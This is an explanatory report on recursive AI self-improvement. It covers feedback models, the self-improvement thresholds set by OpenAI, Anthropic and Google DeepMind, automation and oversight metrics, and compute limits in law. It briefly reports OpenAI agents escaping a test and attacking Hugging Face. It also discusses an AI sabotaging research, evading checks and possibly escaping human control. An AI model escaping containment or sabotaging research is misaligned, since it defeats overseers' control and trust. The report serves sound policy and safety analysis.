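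They also describe how to estimate AI's contribution from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows how much its output depends on that input. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of an AI. At the higher figure, a laboratory would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold with a return of 1. At the lower figure, even the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. This suggests the feedback is still too weak, although those studies compared different tasks and earlier generations of models.

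### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories already have much of the information that would improve the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing
- the shares of research spending that go on people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and how these change
- direct evidence of AI's contribution, such as the proportion of technical advances that AI produced.

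Another proposal is a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they could make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If they answered 20, 60 and 90 per cent, we would know that a shortage of computing power was holding them back much more than a shortage of people. A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive.

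A randomised trial of the models themselves would be the most direct test. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7. If Anthropic randomly gave Opus 4.7 to half of its research teams and Opus 4.8 to the other half, a productivity gain of at least 15 per cent with Opus 4.8 would meet the condition as Cunningham and colleagues calibrate it. The models compared should probably be further apart, because a small error in either score matters a lot when the gap is only one point. If the true gap were half a point, a 15 per cent gain would be equivalent to 32 per cent per point.

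### The returns parameter

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen after AI had replaced all human researchers. They hold hardware fixed and define r as the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research doubles.

In their simplified model, AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Suppose each AI writes one paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of AIs. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months.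 Between these cases, the doubling time stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, which means that r is 1.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI's researchers estimate r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1 for AI, so full automation could set off an intelligence explosion even without new chips.

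This r is the return to research, the first of Cunningham and colleagues' three terms. Eth and Davidson don't need the other two because, in their model, doubling software quality doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' figures for today imply that doubling software quality would increase research effort by only 48 per cent.

The two papers can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose r is 1.4, and doubling efficiency currently raises research effort by 48 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.566. Multiplying the two gives 0.79, which is below 1, so progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration. Eth and Davidson would still predict an explosion once AI did all the research, if doubling efficiency then doubled research effort.

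Ho and Whitfill doubt that it would, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If two-thirds of research effort depends on computing power and the chips stay the same, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26 per cent. We then have to divide r by three, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1. If progress can't continue at all without more experiments, no value of r would be high enough.

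Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, research effort still doubles. That depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test this directly by checking which improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones.

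### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if the number is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements to AI:

reproduction number = gain × closure / hardening.

Gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after checking, training and deployment. Hardening is how much more difficult research becomes as AI improves. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of this gain reaches the next system, and research becomes 4 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 6 × 0.5 / 4, or 0.75, and the effect dies away. If better testing raised closure to 80 per cent, the number would be 1.2 and the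 effect would grow.

| | What stays fixed | Who does the research | What must exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour and computing power | People and AI | The product of three terms |
| Eth and Davidson | Hardware | AI alone | The return to research |
| Burtsev | Baseline research productivity | People and AI in any mix | The reproduction number |

Burtsev notes that his condition is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues'. The two conditions are the same if we measure AI's capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate then corresponds to a reproduction number of 0.56.

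Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI completes a fixed set of research tasks, so capability can rise without any gain in training efficiency. For example, an AI that became ten times cheaper to run but no cheaper to train would be more capable on Burtsev's scale. Cunningham and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, where making AI researchers cheaper to run adds a separate feedback loop. They think this loop is currently weak. In a METR study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human researchers kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed.

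Burtsev also accounts for the delay before an improvement helps researchers. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits the speed of any acceleration. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers there are. Soon after the reproduction number passes 1, the acceleration might be too slow to notice.

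The reproduction number can also be below 1 within each laboratory but above 1 for all of them together. Suppose 10 units of improvement in either of two laboratories lead to 7 more there in the next cycle and, through published papers and shared tools, to 4 in the other. Each laboratory alone would have a reproduction number of 0.7, so its improvements would get smaller each cycle. But if both start with 10 units, each has 7 + 4 = 11 in the next cycle, which makes the combined number 1.1. A regulator who measured the feedback inside a single company could miss this growth.

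### What counts as an outside input

AI companies use the money from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power as an outside input in their main calculation, but they also consider a version in which chips bought with AI revenue count as part of the feedback. If these purchases contributed 0.5, the total would rise from 0.56 to 1.06 and pass the threshold. Two people who agreed about every number could therefore disagree about whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration, because only one of them counts chips bought with AI revenue as an outside input.

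Nobody knows how large this contribution is, since estimating it requires five more elasticities. Spending also doesn't always add chips quickly. For example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How the feedback could weaken

Elasticities can change as AI improves, because the input in shortest supply begins to limit progress. If AI can write and run experiments but can't judge which ones are worth running, progress will depend more and more on the few people who can. Training compute could also become a limit. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found these improvements because they expected to have more chips every year. A laboratory with a fixed supply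 would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

Data is another possible limit. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress has really come from better training data. Filtering out poor text probably helps only once, but AI may be able to design new training exercises for its successors, so data might not hold back progress for long.

Feedback can also run out when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two jobs, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI doubles the efficiency of that job, the total falls, from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The total always stays above 50, so overall efficiency can't double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think growth spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of research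 than others.

For a similar reason, algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's broader abilities did not. AI can learn fastest where results are easy to check, such as when it tries to speed up a program. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency covers only the abilities that help with AI research, so a laboratory could meet it without being on the way to a superintelligence. But progress could also spread from narrow abilities to broad ones. For example, an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything.

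### How far could it go?

A laboratory that meets the condition today knows only that progress is accelerating now. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, as in the bottom row of the first table. The first five doublings take 46 months and make algorithms 32 times as efficient. The record up to that point is the same whether the elasticity then stays at 1.2 or drops to 0.8. If it stays at 1.2, efficiency passes every finite level by about month 93. If it drops to 0.8, the next five doublings take 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 and 12 months, so at about month 93 efficiency is 1,024 times its original level and each doubling is taking longer than the last.

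Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if its rate of improvement always rises at least as fast as capability raised to some fixed power greater than 1. They propose testing for this by estimating that power, called the elasticity, from records of AI's performance. But the proof requires the elasticity to stay above 1 forever, and records of past performance can't establish that.

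The choice of scale affects the test, although they claim it doesn't. Suppose a capability score goes from 100 to 110 to 121, growing by 10 per cent each time, so the elasticity is 1. If we subtract 50 from every score, the scores become 50, 60 and 71. Growth now falls from 20 per cent to 18, and the elasticity is below 1, although the system is the same. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they look for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of amounts of compute and has a natural zero.

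Burtsev simulates how acceleration might end. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of current research methods, and research becomes much harder near that limit. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and sets the baseline so that AGI arrives in 24 years without any feedback.

| Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
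| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 3, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.1 to 0.3. The acceleration ends long before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. A major discovery could also move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev chose these gains to illustrate different possibilities, and nobody has measured the real gain, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can bring superintelligence much sooner without ever sustaining its own acceleration. With a gain of 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner even though the reproduction number never gets near 1.

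## Thresholds in company frameworks, laws and treaties

An AI company that promises to act when AI speeds up AI development has to decide how much acceleration counts and who will judge whether it has happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for this acceleration into voluntary safety frameworks. Legislators have mostly regulated by training compute, which is much easier to check.

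### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to tighten its security. The "Critical" level is for a model that can recursively improve itself, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough:

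- a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- a lagging indicator, which is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

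Neither indicator requires full automation. Research could run five times as fast while people still chose every project, whereas Favaro and Clark's definition requires AI to work without people. The looser standard suits the risk OpenAI describes, that new dangers could appear faster than its staff can find and deal with them. But an executive who wanted to avoid a halt could point to the words "fully automated" and argue that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

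OpenAI gives no test for its leading indicator, a "superhuman" research scientist. Models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should explain what more a model must do to count as a superhuman research scientist.

The lagging indicator is more precise, but it is met late. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, which implies that it took 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means 16 weeks, the model would cause four generations of improvement, or 80 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it met the condition. OpenAI could stop sooner, but it would not have to under this indicator. The framework also doesn't define how large an improvement has to be to count as a generation.

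In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Experts disagreed about whether the attack met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to meet that threshold is to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems without human help. One expert thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

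OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released the model, so the Critical label led to extra precautions but did not end development.

OpenAI makes these decisions itself. According to the forum post, self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in GPT-5.5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. By November the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that an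 internal advisory group may review the company's decisions and a board committee may oversee them.

### Anthropic's doubling of progress

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a lower threshold for acceleration. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI's overall capabilities began to improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

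The rate has to be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so it doesn't have to wait several months for confirmation.

An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. Productivity is much easier to double, since progress also depends on the supply of chips.

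In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two years of progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, overall progress would therefore be only 1.5 times as fast.

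A company could also achieve an 81-fold gain without help from AI, by increasing its compute 27-fold while algorithms improved at their usual rate. Anthropic's threshold excludes this case, but if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew ninefold in a year, people could disagree about how much of the doubling was due to AI.

Anthropic has so far found no sustained doubling that it attributes to AI. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

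Anthropic clarified the definition in the same year that it weakened the consequences of crossing the threshold. Under the previous policy, it would have stopped training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, but not just because its own model has crossed the threshold. Crossing it does require Anthropic to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version omits important information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

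### Google DeepMind's research levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines one threshold by a model's past effect on AI progress and another by its abilities. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become "substantially" faster than in the past. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at about the same cost.

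The acceleration level is defined by its effect and has no numerical threshold. The automation level is ambiguous because "any" could mean at least one team or every team. If Google has 40 such teams and a model can replace only one of them, the model meets the first reading but not the second. Google probably means every team, and models might not reach that threshold until years later.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft of the model at each level, and emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt the measures for the higher level. It can accept weaker security if it matches what other companies use for similar models. Reaching either level does not automatically stop development, but Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing such a model or using it internally in high-risk ways.

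| Company | Ability that counts | Acceleration that counts | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Halt until it specifies safeguards |
| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Outside review if the public risk report omits too much; delay if well ahead of competitors |
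| Google DeepMind | Replaces any capabilities team, at similar cost | "Substantially" faster than before | Stronger security and a review before use |

If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year while people continued to direct the research, it would almost certainly meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

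Google DeepMind may assess these levels using its own records of how much AI has sped up its research, as well as formal tests. Such records are probably better evidence than any benchmark, but outsiders can't inspect them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, calls the update an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement.

### How the companies measure automation

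The simplest measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude had written or helped to write 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by May 2026, and that OpenAI's president had given a similar figure for his company in April.

These figures don't measure how much faster research has become. If a researcher spends 30 per cent of her time writing code and AI takes over 80 per cent of that work, she saves 24 per cent of her time and can work about 1.3 times as fast. AI's share of code can also rise without saving any time. If people still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, its share is again 80 per cent.

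Anthropic also had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. Claude Code solved fewer than 20 per cent of the open-ended problems in September 2025 and 76 per cent in May 2026. These problems had no clear criteria for success, so the result depends heavily on how Anthropic decided which were solved.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades research by how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic classed 26 per cent of its AI research and development as AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

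Anthropic used its own models to rate the projects. If a model wrongly put one in ten of the other projects in this category, a true share of 18 per cent would appear as 26 per cent. The February figure suggests that this was not happening then, because that error rate would have produced a figure of about 10 per cent even if Claude had led no projects. However, the projects may have become harder to classify since then. Anthropic could check the ratings by having outside researchers grade a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings.

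OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the research. OpenAI reported how often its agents succeeded and how often people had to intervene, for tasks of different lengths. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, so a high success rate does not show that an agent needs little supervision.

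Willison (2026) points to OpenAI's chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI, which rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. It climbed steeply from late July, which he guesses was because staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input, and it can quadruple when researchers switch to a model that costs four times as much, even if they achieve no more.

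Anthropic's high figures are compatible with its finding of no sustained doubling. If Claude did 26 per cent of the research instantly and the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Even if algorithms also improved 1.35 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast in Anthropic's example, because compute would still triple each year.

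*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic would not have to do anything if its share rose from 26 to 60 per cent, unless it also judged that one of its formal thresholds had been crossed.

### Measuring oversight as well as speed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent and effects of automation. It focuses particularly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors.

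Suppose a laboratory's staff make 1,000 code changes a week, which need 200 hours of review and get all 200. AI then increases the number of changes to 5,000 a week, and each takes as long to review as before, so the laboratory needs 1,000 hours of review. If its researchers use the time they save on coding to do 600 hours of review, they check three times as much as before but are still 400 hours short. Better AI could narrow this gap by making fewer errors or helping with the review, or widen it by producing work that people find harder to understand.

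| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on research tasks; randomised comparisons of people and AI |
| How much does it do? | Researchers' use of time; number of researchers; use of computing power; share of spending that goes on capital rather than labour |
| Do people still have control? | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; what AI has permission to do; errors that reviewers missed; attempts by AI to subvert the research |

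Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together. If researchers spend less time writing code, they may be reviewing more or leaving AI unsupervised. More use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be particularly worrying if reviewers were also missing more errors. The metrics should also distinguish safety research from research into new capabilities, since AI might speed up one much more than the other.

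Another proposal is for a company to test its oversight by instructing an AI to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling experiments, and seeing whether its normal checks catch the AI. If they catch 45 attempts out of 50, the company has an observable result to compare with next year's. But an AI that sabotaged research on its own initiative might choose subtler methods.

Companies may not want to publish how they divide their computing power, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Chan and colleagues don't specify when automation becomes excessive. A company could set its own threshold, for example by promising to give its agents no new permissions while more than 5 per cent of serious errors go unnoticed for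 a month. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but staff and auditors could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

OpenAI has proposed international standards that would include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing models. In the proposal, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI states that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement isn't happening today. A review triggered only by full autonomy would miss the stage at which people still take part in the research but no longer understand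 much of it.

### Superintelligence in American law and policy

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals for long periods without supervision, matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly let it escape human control. The definition also covers AI that somebody could easily modify to meet these conditions.

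This definition is much broader than most definitions of superintelligence because it includes an AI that only matches people, and does so on most tasks rather than all. The last condition would be hard to apply in court because it concerns what an AI might be able to do and what could plausibly follow. One lawyer could argue that any coding agent that can edit its own instructions already meets the condition, and another could reply that no such agent has a plausible way to escape.

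The bill's main obligation avoids the problem because it depends on training compute. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a government testing programme. The bill's definition of superintelligence describes what the testers should look for, and the programme would help Congress assess how close such systems were to it.

Trump and six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They can keep these promises without deciding whether anyone has built a superintelligence, much as OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need a profit test for AGI. The accord's weakness is that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki,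 OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested company frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards, perhaps with outside auditors.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws affect what companies publish. For example, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit them.

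The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty with a much lower limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The draft defines superintelligence by a result, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not need to apply this definition, because they would monitor chips and training runs.

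Anyone with the training records can calculate whether a model exceeds these limits. For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

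It is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, and MIRI's treaty would ban it. People can determine this without agreeing on what intelligence is.

A given number of operations produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed limit on operations allows increasingly capable models. Suppose a capability that worries regulators takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how soon a developer could reach it within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, using three of the published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.

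| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |

With threefold growth, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep it at the same level of capability. These dates may be too early, because many algorithmic improvements might help less in small training runs. Progress might also slow if nobody could legally run large experiments.

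MIRI's draft deals with the problem partly by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. This would help to preserve the limit, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre. The EU takes a milder approach and lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, though the Commission has to notice in time that the old number no longer works.

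A fixed threshold can become too strict as well as too lax. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 50 per cent a year, a training run that costs $30 million today will cost about $9 million in three years. Many more companies will cross the threshold, some with models that are ordinary by then. Meanwhile, a more efficient developer could build one of the best models in the world without reaching the threshold.

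The AI Act allows for the compute threshold being wrong in either direction. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, for example because it is unusually capable or has very many users. Officials can use compute to decide easy cases quickly, but in disputed cases they still have to compare what the models can do.
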